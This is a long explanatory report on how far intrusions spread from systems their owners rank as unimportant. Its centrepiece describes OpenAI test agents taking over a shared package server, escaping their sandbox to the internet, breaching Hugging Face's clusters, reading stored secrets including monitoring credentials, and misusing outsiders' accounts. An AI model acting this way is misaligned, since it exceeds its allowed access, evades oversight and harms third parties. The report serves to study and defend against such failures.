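The agents at PocketOS and Replit used access that somebody had granted, even if by mistake, whereas OpenAI's agents got past restrictions the company had deliberately set. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August describes how its systems were connected and how its staff had responded to several earlier warnings.

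### What the package server connected

Programmers usually download some of their code from public sites as packages, which are ready-made pieces of software. An agent that writes or tests software needs packages too, but if its environment had an internet connection to download them, it could also contact other sites. OpenAI therefore ran its own package server, JFrog's Artifactory, inside its research network. The server fetched packages from outside and kept copies, so the test environments did not need to contact a public site.

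OpenAI wanted the package server to improve security by reducing direct contact with the outside, and to make installing software more reliable. Each test run also had its own container, with separate files and network settings. Anyone who inspected the containers one at a time would have found each reasonably well isolated.

In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (2026), the security engineer Marius Horatau explained that the weakness was in the resources the containers shared. Every agent could reach the package server, and many logged in with the same credential, so the server could not distinguish one run from another. The server also had internet access so that it could fetch packages. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* describes the result as an allowed dependency that became an internet path.

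In early June, an administrator drawing the graph from the first section would probably have left out this path and drawn no arrow from a test environment to the server, because permission to fetch packages is not supposed to give anyone control of it. The agents then found flaws that did give them control. The test environments all had similar access, so a flaw that worked from one was likely to work from many others and could add many arrows at once.

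This makes a shared service hard to assess one user at a time. Suppose, hypothetically, that 1,000 environments use a package server, and the agent in each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking it over. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one agent succeeds is about 63%, even though someone assessing a single environment could fairly call it secure. An agent that succeeds can then reach whatever the server can reach. The same calculation applies to any service that many agents share.

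Whoever controlled the server could also affect the environments that relied on it. OpenAI confirmed that agents had replaced one of the server's stored items with their own version under a trusted name. It found no evidence that another run had used the replacement.

OpenAI (2026) called the test environment "highly isolated" in its first public account, on 21 July, and said network access was limited to installing packages through the server. OpenAI wrote this after the breach, so its staff probably thought of the environment the same way beforehand. It has not published how it ranked the server's importance. Many companies would rank a package server about as low as the documentation server in the earlier example, since it mostly holds copies of public software and engineers can wait a few hours if it fails.

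### Warnings that did not stop the tests

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. The table is based on OpenAI's account of what its staff noticed and what they did about it.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Suspicious activity in the research network, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
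| 4–5 July | The package server failed, and responders found that someone had taken it over | Took it offline, revoked agents' credentials and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | No new alert that OpenAI has reported | Restarted its cybersecurity tests |
| 17 July | Hugging Face's public notice of a break-in | Asked, as a customer, whether the break-in affected its own data |
| 19 July | Unusual activity by accounts belonging to the package server | Began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert |
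| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | Contacted Hugging Face and learned that its agents were responsible |

There had been warning signs before June. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that, a month before the first alert, an internal team had seen agents misusing the package server and reaching the internet without permission. The Stack cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI had been warned that its training approach could lead to a breakaway hacking incident.

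The responders on 27 June correctly identified the source of the alert and saw that agents were using the package server to reach other parts of the network. They did not discover that agents had gained administrator control of the server the day before, and nobody at OpenAI knew this until 5 July.

OpenAI has not explained why the on-call staff let the run continue, but the alert may have looked minor because of the kind of test being run. Agents in ExploitGym are told to attack software, so a network monitor will sometimes report what looks like an attack during the test. Once responders had traced the alert to the test, they may have thought they had explained it. The link to the test would have ruled out an outside attacker, but it was little evidence of how far the activity could spread. The agents were supposed to attack targets inside their own environments, but this activity involved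 a server that other environments also used.

Fewer specialists may also have been available because 27 June was a Saturday, although OpenAI does not mention this as a factor.

OpenAI investigated fully only after traffic from agents overloaded the server and it stopped working late on 4 July. Staff restoring it found an unauthorised user and other signs of a takeover. People mostly notice a package server when it is unavailable, and this one had continued to supply packages for more than a week while the agents controlled it.

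Even then, OpenAI acknowledged, its incident response leaders did not realise how significant the agents' activity on the server was. One team had seen part of it in May, the on-call staff had seen another part in June, and the July responders had the evidence of the takeover. Somebody would have had to combine these observations to estimate the server's blast radius.

### What the July repairs left in place

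On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new test runs, blocked the flawed functions and restricted the requests that agents could send. It also reported the flaw to JFrog. The rebuilt server came online early on 6 July, and three early attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed.

Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet again. The rebuilt server had been running for less than 47 hours, and the cybersecurity tests had resumed the day before.

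The repairs addressed the known flaw and the shared credential, but the test environments could still reach the server, and the server could still reach outside, so one new flaw was enough to reconnect the test environments to the outside. Microsoft's response to its own breach, a second login check, had a similar weakness.

OpenAI's decision to restart the tests depended on how likely the package server was to have another flaw. Its users were agents whose task was to find flaws, and they had just found one in it. That made it harder to justify fixing the server and putting it back into service, as a company might reasonably do with ordinary users. After the breach, OpenAI removed the server from the test environments.

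OpenAI also now expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert about it is false. The 27 June alert was genuine, so this rule would have favoured stopping the run even though the responders knew the alert's source. But OpenAI describes the rule as part of a new system that monitors agents' written reasoning, so it might not cover a network alert like that one. OpenAI says the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

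### From one data worker to several clusters

Hugging Face's computers automatically process the datasets that users upload. In its first notice, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company traced the break-in to one of the workers that do this processing. The work is routine, but it requires opening files from people Hugging Face doesn't know.

According to OpenAI, an agent first ran a command on a worker at 16:07 UTC on Saturday 11 July. In under 13 hours, the agents went from that one worker to administrator-level access on several clusters, which are groups of machines that run a company's software together. They eventually ran their own code on 41 workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

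The workers were connected to far more than their task required. An account on one worker could read a credential for the tool that manages access to Hugging Face's clusters. With that credential, an agent could list about 54 destinations. The clusters also stored credentials for databases, source code, staff messaging and dozens of outside services.

One of the stored credentials was for Hugging Face's private network. Hugging Face had restricted access to its source code by network location, and this credential let the agents connect an outside machine as if it belonged to that network. The restriction therefore depended on how well the credential was protected, just as the security of LastPass's backups had depended on keys that employees kept elsewhere.

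Some of Hugging Face's permissions worked as intended. One agent obtained a worker's temporary credential, which let it see that worker and the machine it ran on. When the agent tried to list other parts of the cluster or read stored secrets, Hugging Face's systems blocked it. But other agents had found a more powerful credential on the same kind of worker. A worker's reachable consequence, C(h), depends on the most powerful credential an intruder can get from it, so limiting one credential does little good if a more powerful one remains.

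The spread happened over a weekend, and Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on Monday 13 July. It has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

OpenAI did not notice the breach as it happened and learned of its own part a week later, a delay that Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, attributed to inadequate monitoring. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the two companies made the connection when OpenAI asked Hugging Face on 20 July to cancel some credentials that OpenAI had found in its own investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because an intruder had used them.

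### The spread inside OpenAI's research cloud

The alert that led to this discovery was about agents spreading separately within OpenAI. On 19 July they gained full control of a machine that ran the package server, moved on to other machines and became administrators of the cluster. According to Willison, some service accounts there had more permissions than they needed. The agents also read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security monitoring tool that had raised the alert, so an intruder with different aims might have tried to interfere with the tool.

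OpenAI's monitoring detected this activity and raised an alert at 12:03 UTC. The agents had read the secrets by about 14:43, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. If the 30-minute rule had applied, OpenAI might have paused the tests about two hours before the agents read the secrets. In 2023, Cloudflare's security team had reacted faster to an intruder who was working much more slowly.

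On the same day, a different model in a separate test run found a stolen signing key in the package server's storage and used it to create a new administrator credential. Horatau argued that OpenAI's first clean-up had left the key behind. But OpenAI's timeline dates the key's theft to 13 July, a week after the rebuild, so it probably came from a second takeover that nobody had noticed. In either case, the second model could use what earlier agents had left without repeating their work.

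This is a particular problem with shared storage. Anything an agent saves on a shared server remains there after its run ends and its container disappears, and another agent with a different task may find it. A developer may overlook this by assuming that the agent's effects end with its run.

### What stayed protected

Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the public models, datasets or applications on its site, and it verified that its published software was clean. Its first notice was more careful than Microsoft's or LastPass's, because the company said it was still working out whether the breach had affected customer data.

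Hugging Face gave more detail on 27 July in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), whose summary Bruce Schneier quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The company reported that the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets, whose names and files suggested a connection with the cybersecurity tests. The agents had also read some technical records of searches.

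This was a small loss given how much the agents could reach, but it's weak evidence that Hugging Face's barriers protected everything else. The agents went there because they thought the site might hold material about their test, so they had little reason to take other customers' data. A thief with the same access might have done much more harm. The agents were even able to change a private source code repository and propose the change for inclusion in Hugging Face's software, although nobody merged or released it.

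OpenAI reported no effect on customer data or its products. It did not say what separated the research cloud from the systems that hold customer data, or whether any agent had tried to cross from one to the other. So the boundary may have been strong, or the agents may not have tested it.

The incident still had serious consequences for OpenAI. It had to rebuild the compromised cluster, and it stopped all work on the research model most responsible for the breach. Axios reported in late August that OpenAI was delaying the release of its next model, Astra, while it reviewed its safety practices, and that Alabama's attorney general had issued a subpoena. As at Cloudflare, an estimate based only on the data lost would have left out most of these consequences.

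The clearest example of a barrier that worked was at Modal, which rents out computing power. A customer had left an application open to the internet without a login. Agents took over the application's container and used it as a base for their attack on Hugging Face. Modal confirmed that its "platform and isolation were not compromised in any way".

Modal's isolation protected the platform and its other customers but not Hugging Face, because the container could still use the internet. Even without the container's credentials, the agents could use it as a computer outside OpenAI's network from which to contact other companies. The application's owner might still have given the container a low C(h) after examining every credential in it and finding nothing dangerous.

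The agents also used other people's accounts. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI counted four accounts on four other services as part of the incident, and the agents had only read data in two of those accounts. OpenAI had seen no evidence of wider harm to those services. The incident still affected outsiders, because the agents took private data from Hugging Face and misused accounts belonging to people with no connection to the test.

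### How far the case applies to ordinary agents

Most developers use these agents under different conditions. OpenAI had turned off safeguards to measure the most the models could do. It had also given some agents far more time to reason than its customers can buy, and trained the main model involved to be highly persistent. The test has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved, so some agents may have been working on problems with no legitimate solution.

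OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software it uses in its products. In preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure outside the task could fall by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also found that a second model that reviews riskier actions before they happen would have flagged most of the dangerous ones.

These are large improvements, but OpenAI published only the size of the drop, not how often the attacks occurred before or after it. If agents without safeguards attacked infrastructure in 1 in 20 tasks (an invented rate), a hundredfold drop would leave 1 in 2,000. A company whose agents completed 50,000 such tasks a year would still have about 25 attacks a year. Ordinary office work should produce far fewer, because it doesn't ask an agent to look for flaws.

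The behaviour began outside cybersecurity testing. OpenAI traced one of the earliest attacks on the package server to 8 May, when an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet. The agent could not open linked files it needed, so it tried to break into the server to get them, but failed. This was an experimental setting, but broken links and missing files are common in ordinary work, and a developer would not expect a spreadsheet task to put the package server at risk.

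According to Axios, Anthropic and Meta disclosed in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release testing. Because these incidents happened in tests too, they are better evidence of how companies contain powerful models than of how often customers' agents misbehave.

Horatau disputed that the models' abilities were the main cause of the breach. He called it a "classic security isolation/segregation failure" and wrote that most medium-sized organisations would recognise similar weaknesses in their own systems. He pointed out that web browser designers have long assumed that an attacker will eventually break out of an isolated environment, so they add further barriers outside it. OpenAI had put agents trained to find flaws into an environment that depended too much on a single shared server.

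OpenAI put more emphasis on what the models could do. The models found flaws that nobody had reported before, and OpenAI argued the breach showed that abilities measured on simulated networks also apply to real ones. But it accepted much of the criticism of its design. It concluded that blocking direct internet access was not enough when an agent could reach shared services that provided "transitive paths" to the outside. Its new test environments have two independent layers of network restrictions, so a flaw in one service should no longer be enough to let an agent out.

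The breach depended on both the agent's capability and the server's weak design. A less capable agent might never have found the flaws, and finding them would have been much less useful if the server had been unable to reach the internet. Companies can restrict what a shared server contacts more easily than they can control how capable the next model will be.

There is less evidence about OpenAI's decisions than about the attack. CrowdStrike helped check OpenAI's main findings, and two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, reviewed the agents' behaviour. But Forlini reported that OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood to examine only 7 to 13 July, so their review did not cover the 27 June decision to let the test continue or the spread through the research cloud on 19 July.

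At an ordinary company, an agent might be able to change the software customers receive without finding a new flaw or breaking in anywhere. This could happen if the company's package server supplies production software and accepts uploads through a credential that all its agents share. The company could prevent this by giving agents a download-only credential and keeping experimental and production packages on separate servers.

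## How often an intrusion spreads beyond its first system

The expected-harm formula in the first section depends on p, the chance that trouble on one system spreads to others. The incidents described so far can't be used to estimate p, because the harm spread in most of them and that is a large part of why they became public.

### Why breach reports can't give a rate

Suppose intruders take over 10,000 low-ranked systems in a year, and 200 of these intrusions (2%) spread to other systems. Half of the 200 become public, because customers notice the damage or the law requires the victims to report it. Of the 9,800 contained intrusions, only about 10 (0.1%) become public, since few companies announce that someone broke into a test server and found nothing useful. A researcher who collected every public report would have about 110 cases, and the intrusion would have spread in 91% of them.

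The figures are invented, but the bias doesn't depend on the exact numbers. The table keeps both publication rates fixed and changes only the true rate.

| Compromises that really spread | Public cases that spread | Public cases that were contained | Share of public cases that spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 2% | 100 | 10 | 91% |
| 20% | 1,000 | 8 | 99% |

A hundredfold increase in the true rate of spread raises the share of published incidents that spread only from half to nearly all. To estimate the true rate from that share, a researcher would need to know how often companies publish incidents that spread and how often they publish contained ones, but contained incidents that stay private can't be counted. Companies' first statements add an error in the opposite direction, as when early notices from Microsoft and LastPass understated the extent of the harm.

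A true rate of 2% would support the containment assumption for any single incident, but less so for a company that has many. If 50 compromises each have an independent 2% chance of spreading, the probability that at least one spreads is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. The chances may not be independent, for example if the same administrator password works on all 50 systems. In that case, the company would be less likely to see any spread, but if one compromise spread, most of the others probably would too.

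### Heat-ray's map of one large organisation

Researchers can avoid publication bias by studying a network's permissions instead of its break-ins. They draw the same kind of graph as in the first section, with points (nodes) connected by arrows (edges). One node is reachable from another if a path of edges leads to it. Researchers can then start from any machine, including the thousands no intruder has touched, and count how many others are reachable.

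Three Microsoft researchers, Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, in *Heat-ray* (2009), did this for a single organisation with 197,631 machines. Their nodes were machines, user accounts and security groups, which are lists of accounts that share the same rights. They used four kinds of edge:

- from a machine to an account that had logged in to it
- from an account to a group it belonged to
- from an account to a machine it could administer
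- from a group to a machine its members could administer

The login edges came from eight and a half days of records in March 2007. They matter because an intruder on a machine can use the credentials of whoever logs in to it, as in Microsoft's example of the shared server. The researchers called a chain of such takeovers an identity snowball attack.

The researchers picked 1,000 machines at random from those that somebody had used during the period. An intruder starting from any one of 981 of these could have taken over more than 1,000 others. In a separate simulation, the researchers assumed that each login's credentials disappeared from the machine immediately after the login, an assumption that favours the defenders. An intruder starting from the median machine could still have taken over more than 700 others within a day.

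Dunagan and colleagues describe how an administrator who is preparing a machine for a presentation, without knowing who will give it, might grant rights to a large existing group and forget to revoke them afterwards. Another administrator might write a script that installs updates by logging in to every machine with one powerful account, so that an intruder on any of those machines could take over all the rest. Each decision seems reasonable to the person who makes it, and nobody is responsible for checking their combined effect.

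Heat-ray also proposed repairs. In the first round, the researchers accepted changes to the rights of nine groups and to 69 automated scripts, which would have cut the number of dangerous starting points from 981 in 1,000 to 453. Ten rounds would have cut it to 41. They then tried simpler rules, such as finding the accounts with the most rights and limiting where they log in. Even the best combination of these rules left more than 240, because the rules were applied to each account or group separately, without considering its position in the network.

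The 98% figure describes what an intruder could have done, assuming that administrator rights on a machine were enough to take it over. The researchers acknowledged that firewalls would sometimes prevent this. The danger was present on almost every machine, but as far as they knew, nobody had yet carried out such an attack inside a large company. A company with the same permissions could therefore have had years of contained incidents and concluded that its network was well divided.

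### Why maps of different networks disagree

Powell's 2019 contagion model, described in the first section, gave quite different results for a Windows network of 3,791 systems. It treats an intruder as an infection that spreads through connections between systems until it can reach no more. After Powell merged near-identical systems, 3,389 remained. An intruder on one of them could reach 2.9 others on average, and 889 had no connection to any other system through local administrator accounts. He identified 56 systems, or roughly 1.5%, as unusually good starting points for an intruder, and the two most prominent each led to 80 others.

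All 56 were workstations, employees' ordinary desk computers. A company ranking its systems by function would have put most of them near the bottom. But workstations were also where an intruder was most likely to enter, because many intrusions begin with a deceptive email to an employee. Powell calculated that an intruder who entered this way had about a 3% chance of landing on one of the 56, twice the chance that a randomly chosen system would be one of them.

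An average of 2.9 can understate the risk because it counts all systems equally, whatever they hold. In Powell's network, two systems each accepted administrator logins from 1,853 others, more than half the network. If either held something valuable, C(h) would have been high for more than half of all systems, even though an intruder could have reached almost nothing else from most of them.

The low average also depended on which edges Powell included. His first map included only the permanent rights of local administrator accounts and had 8,747 edges. When he added the credentials that people leave behind when they log in, as Heat-ray did, the number rose to 547,334. The extra edges came from only 362 systems, about a tenth of the network. Someone could have correctly judged one of those systems harmless on a day when no administrator was logged in, but the next administrator login would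 have made it a risk.

Chen, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Enterprise Cyber Resiliency Against Lateral Movement*, define reachability as a fraction: the share of all machines that an intruder can reach from a given set of starting points. Part of their calculation uses only the list of who can log in to what. Let r be a column with one entry for each machine, 1 if the intruder controls it and 0 if not. Let S be a table whose entry for any two machines is the number of people who can log in to both. Then each step of the intrusion is:

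r(next) = T(r + S × r)

T replaces any number above 1 with 1, since an intruder can't control a machine twice. The calculation repeats until r stops changing. Reachability is the share of entries in r that equal 1.

In the earlier example, suppose one engineer can log in to the documentation server and the build server, and another to the build server and the customer database. If an intruder starts on the documentation server, r = (1, 0, 0). After one step r is (1, 1, 0), and after two it is (1, 1, 1), so the reachability is 100% even though nobody can log in to all three machines.

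Chen and colleagues applied a fuller version, which also included network traffic between machines, to data from a large company with 4,474 machines. An intruder starting from five randomly chosen machines could reach more than half of the network. The researchers assigned each machine's level of protection and each application's weaknesses at random, so the result reflects the company's connections better than its actual defences.

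| Study | Machines | Edges counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dunagan and colleagues | 197,631 | Administrator rights, group memberships and recent logins | 98% of sampled machines led to more than 1,000 others |
| Powell | 3,389 after merging | Local administrator accounts only | Each system led to 2.9 others on average |
| Chen and colleagues | 4,474 | Any right to log in, and network traffic | Five machines led to more than half of the network |

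Some of the disagreement must come from real differences between the organisations. Powell warned that his numbers were specific to one network, and the same is true of the others. But much of it probably comes from what each study counted as an edge. Chen and colleagues counted any login as a way in, whereas Powell required administrator rights. Chen and colleagues' login edges also run in both directions, so in their model an intruder who can get from a test server to a database can also get back.

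A map of the paths between a company's systems can't show how often intrusions spread, because an intruder may stop before using a path that exists. A complete map could only give an upper limit. If a quarter of the systems had no path to any other, and intruders were equally likely to start anywhere, at most three quarters of intrusions could spread. In practice even this limit is uncertain, because maps leave out some paths, such as those created by a reused password or a key in a support ticket.

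### Dead ends and choke points

XM Cyber, which sells software for finding attack routes, and the Cyentia Institute, a research firm, analysed a much larger set of organisations in 2022. They counted exposures, which are weaknesses an intruder could use, such as a missing update, an insecure setting or a stored password. About 75% of exposures did not lead to a critical asset. About 2% lay on choke points, where many routes to critical assets meet. Yet most critical assets were only a few steps from a system that an intruder might break into first.

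A developer might read the first figure as saying that three quarters of machines are safe places for an agent. But an exposure is not a host, and one machine can have many. Suppose every machine in a company has four exposures and a quarter of all exposures lead to something critical. The share of machines that lead to something critical then depends on how those exposures are distributed:

- If they are all on the same machines, 25% of machines lead to something critical.
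- If they are scattered at random, about 68% do.
- If each machine has exactly one, all of them do.

An agent or intruder on a machine can use any of its exposures, so the machine offers no route to other systems only if none of those exposures does.

The three findings are consistent because many routes lead to the same place. In a hypothetical network with 1,000 exposures, 750 lead nowhere, 230 lead to a choke point, which is a server that administrators use to manage other machines, and 20 are on that server. An intruder who uses any of the 230 is two steps from everything the administrators control, including the critical systems.

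XM Cyber has an interest in all three results, because if most weaknesses don't matter and a few matter a great deal, companies need a tool to tell them apart. Its data also came from organisations that had chosen to use such a tool, and they may have been more careful or more worried than average. Heat-ray provides separate evidence that a few connections are very important. In its first round, 78 changes would have removed more than half of the dangerous starting points in a network of almost 200,000 machines.

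Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in a second dataset, which contained traces of real lateral movement and covered 2,010 machines and 2,001 paths, all starting from one compromised machine. Without extra protection, an intruder could reach almost the whole network. If the defender protected the right connections, fewer than 1.5% of the total, the intruder could reach only about 10% of it. One wrong decision about a machine on a choke point can therefore matter more than many correct decisions about other machines, and a developer who knows only what a machine is for cannot tell whether it is on a choke point.

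### Whom investigators' figures leave out

Companies that investigate break-ins, such as Mandiant and Sophos, see many incidents that never become public. Their case files should therefore be less affected by publication bias, but they are still skewed by which victims call for help. Suppose a thousand compromises occur and the victims' own staff clean up 900 of them before they spread. The victims call in investigators for the other 100, of which 80 have spread to other systems. The investigators would correctly report lateral movement in 80% of their cases, although the overall rate was 8%.

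Other organisations that count intrusions see a different part of the problem.

| Who counts | What they see | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators hired after a break-in | Incidents serious enough to justify outside help | Intrusions that the victim's staff dealt with or nobody noticed |
| Companies that monitor customers' machines, such as CrowdStrike and Microsoft | Intrusions on machines that run their software, including some stopped early | Unmonitored machines, which may include forgotten test systems |
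| Government teams that play the intruder in an exercise | How far a skilled team can get | Organisations that don't take part, and intruders who give up or lose interest |

Testers in a government exercise are trying to spread, so a high rate of lateral movement there is more comparable to the results of the graph studies than to a count of incidents. A monitoring company may report a low rate partly because it stopped intruders on their first machine. In that case, the rate would be weak evidence of how often they would have spread without monitoring.

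Powell cited estimates from the late 2010s that intruders took about two hours on average to make their first move to another system. That average is more useful for judging whether a security team could step in than for judging how often intrusions spread. It includes only intruders who moved, so it would be the same whether 2% or 80% of all intruders did. Powell also cited a 2017 study in which intruders stayed undetected for 191 days on average. If both figures were roughly right, few companies at that time could have relied on noticing an intruder before the first move.

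None of these samples is a good test of the containment assumption, which is about systems that their owners consider unimportant. To test it, someone would have to record how the owner ranked the first system before the intrusion, then follow both the incidents that spread and those that did not. The samples also leave out most accidents like the one at PocketOS, which had no intruder to investigate. A developer therefore has to guess p for an agent on a low-ranked server, and should check whether the decision would still be right if the guess were ten times too low.

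### AI models against a hardened test network

Most of the evidence so far concerns human intruders and the methods they had at the time. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models by having them attack simulated company networks. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step attack on one of these networks, called The Last Ones. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps.

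That network was small and weakly defended. For its next major test, described in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), AISI wanted a network with stronger security and no planted way in. The network took five months to design, build and secure, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

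Zero Energy represents a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It has separate divisions for corporate work, system management and research. The models were told to gain administrative control of the research division and received no human help.

| OpenAI model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
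| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, the fastest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its true success rate could still be below 100%, but if it were below about 78%, twelve successes in a row would occur less than 5% of the time. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the network to hold for much longer.

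Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, listed the conditions that made the test easier than an attack on a well-run company:

- AISI had turned off the safeguards that normally limit what the models will do in cyberattacks.
- Security software ran on the machines, but no person or AI system responded to its alerts.
- A Windows feature that helps protect stored credentials was off because it didn't work well in the simulation.
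- The machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
- A mistake in the network's setup gave the models better access at the start than AISI had intended.

The lack of responders is probably the most important of these for containment. The median run lasted more than 15 hours, which would have given an alert security team time to disconnect systems. But OpenAI's agents spread through Hugging Face's real systems in less than 13 hours over a weekend, so a team may not respond even when it has time.

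In other ways the test network was harder to attack than many real ones. Zero Energy was small and new, with no real users and none of the leftover accounts and applications that build up over the years. An intruder could not have found anything like Microsoft's forgotten test application unless AISI had put it there. The test network also had no cloud services, which most companies use, so the results may overstate or understate how far an intruder would get in a real network.

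The setup mistake left a connection that nobody had intended, even though specialists had spent five months on a small network built to be secure and a national agency had checked the design. Most companies have larger networks and spend less time checking them, so their estimates of C(h) are likely to miss connections too.

*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported on 24 November that the NCSC had seen a clear increase in AI-assisted attacks outside the laboratory since September, affecting several sectors. The agency said that none of the weaknesses involved were new, and that the tools did only what a typical attacker could already do. So far, AI seems to have made familiar attacks faster and cheaper, and to have found new routes through hardened networks mainly in tests.

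### Why a dead end may not remain one

Analysts mark an exposure as a dead end when they know of no way to reach other systems from it. The exposed system may have no connection to anything else, in which case even a more skilful intruder could get no further. Or it may connect to a well-protected system, and be a dead end only because nobody has found a flaw in that system. OpenAI's test environments were an example of the second case until its agents found flaws in the package server the environments shared.

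Zero Energy had no planted route, so at least some of its protections were of the second sort. According to Zorz, the models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired tools. AISI had not seen this in its earlier tests. A map drawn from known techniques before the test could have marked as closed some routes that the models then opened.

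A lower cost can also make an apparent dead end worth trying, even if the intruder is no more skilful than before. Suppose a foothold has 20 apparent dead ends, each with a 2% chance of leading somewhere after two days of expert work at $1,000 a day. Trying all of them would cost $40,000 and have about a 33% chance of success. If the target were worth $50,000 to the intruder, the expected return would be about $16,600, which is less than the cost, so a rational intruder would not try. If an AI model could try each one for $168, the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's whole attack on Zero Energy, all 20 would cost $3,360 and be worth trying. The chances and the value of the target are invented, but the example shows how a system can become less safe without any change to its configuration.

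Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said that the danger came from "vulnerabilities that have been tolerated for far too long", which attackers could now find and use on a much larger scale (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Companies tolerate a weakness when they think it leads nowhere or isn't worth an attacker's time, and both judgements depend on who the attacker is.

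The same abilities also help defenders. Horne said that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever, and that the developers of Linux, a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in the previous month. In early November, experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the number of flaws being discovered. If a company installs these fixes quickly, intruders could meet more dead ends than before. But owners usually update critical systems first, so the fixes are less likely to reach systems they consider unimportant.

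The safeguards on public models, which AISI had turned off, also give developers some reassurance, but they are less dependable on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Earlier in 2026, AISI found that these models trailed the leading ones by less than the 6 to 10 months it had found in its 2025 tests. It cautioned that they might not match the most recent advances as quickly. If they do, the abilities that GPT-6.2 Astra showed in November 2026 could be available without safeguards during 2027, when many tokens and test accounts that companies have already judged harmless will still work.

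## How reliably practitioners judge which systems matter

Every breach described so far makes the victim's ranking of its systems look poor, partly because we are judging it in hindsight. Checks that didn't wait for a breach provide better evidence. Researchers have asked many people to rate the same flaws, auditors have examined official rankings, and engineers have found out what stops working when a system goes offline.

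### How far raters agree about a single flaw

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is the standard way to rate how severe a software flaw is. A rater answers eight questions, such as whether an attacker could use the flaw over a network, and a formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10. The score falls into one of five bands, from "none" to "critical". Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, asked 196 people who used CVSS at work to rate four flaws each, from a set of eight. The participants had used CVSS for six and a half years on average.

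The question closest to blast radius is Scope, which concerns whether a flaw in one component can cause harm beyond it. For each of five flaws, about 60% of participants said the harm would stay within the component and 40% said it would not. Two participants picked at random would therefore have agreed about 52% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. One participant wrote, "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses." Participants' answers also matched the official scoring examples only about 52% of the time on average, because for two of the five flaws the majority said the harm would stay within the component when officially it would spread.

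Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated two of their original flaws again, mixed with two they had not seen. Of the 59, 68% put at least one flaw in a different band from before. Overall, 51 of the 118 repeated ratings (43%) changed, 27 upwards and 24 downwards, so people were inconsistent but did not lean much in either direction. Some changes may have been small differences that crossed the line between two bands.

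Years of experience with CVSS made no measurable difference to accuracy. People who consulted the official documents while rating rated more accurately, but 30% of participants had never read them.

These results probably exaggerate everyday disagreement. The researchers deliberately chose questions and types of flaw that experts had described as contentious. Participants also worked alone, whereas workplace assessments usually involve about ten people. Most participants found CVSS useful even though they knew that scores varied.

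A flaw's severity is also different from the criticality of the system it is on. The organisation that maintains CVSS stresses that the score measures severity and should not be used to measure risk. A critical flaw may be on a machine that gives no access to others, while a minor one may be on a server that controls hundreds. The study can't show how well people rank systems, but it does show that experienced people can disagree about whether harm will spread, even for a single, clearly described flaw. To judge a whole server, they would have to answer a similar question about everything on it.

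### What auditors found in official rankings

US federal agencies must rate each information system as low, moderate or high impact, according to the harm it would cause if someone disclosed its information or altered or disabled the system. Under official guidance, they should also consider connected systems, so the rating should cover some of what C(h) measures. Inspectors general, the agencies' independent auditors, sometimes check whether it does.

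TVA Office of the Inspector General's *Information Systems Categorization Process* (2019) is an audit of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned electricity supplier. The auditors found that security staff understood the rating process well and had documented it clearly. They then looked at how the company had recorded connections for ten systems related to critical infrastructure:

| Record of connected systems | Systems |
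|---|---|
| Considered and documented properly | 4 |
| Mentioned connections without naming the other systems | 3 |
| Named the other systems, some of which had no rating | 2 |
| Auditors could not confirm the connections | 1 |

The company's inventory also included 75 websites, 19 systems related to private information and 46 components of larger systems that nobody had rated. Staff attributed the missing ratings to a backlog.

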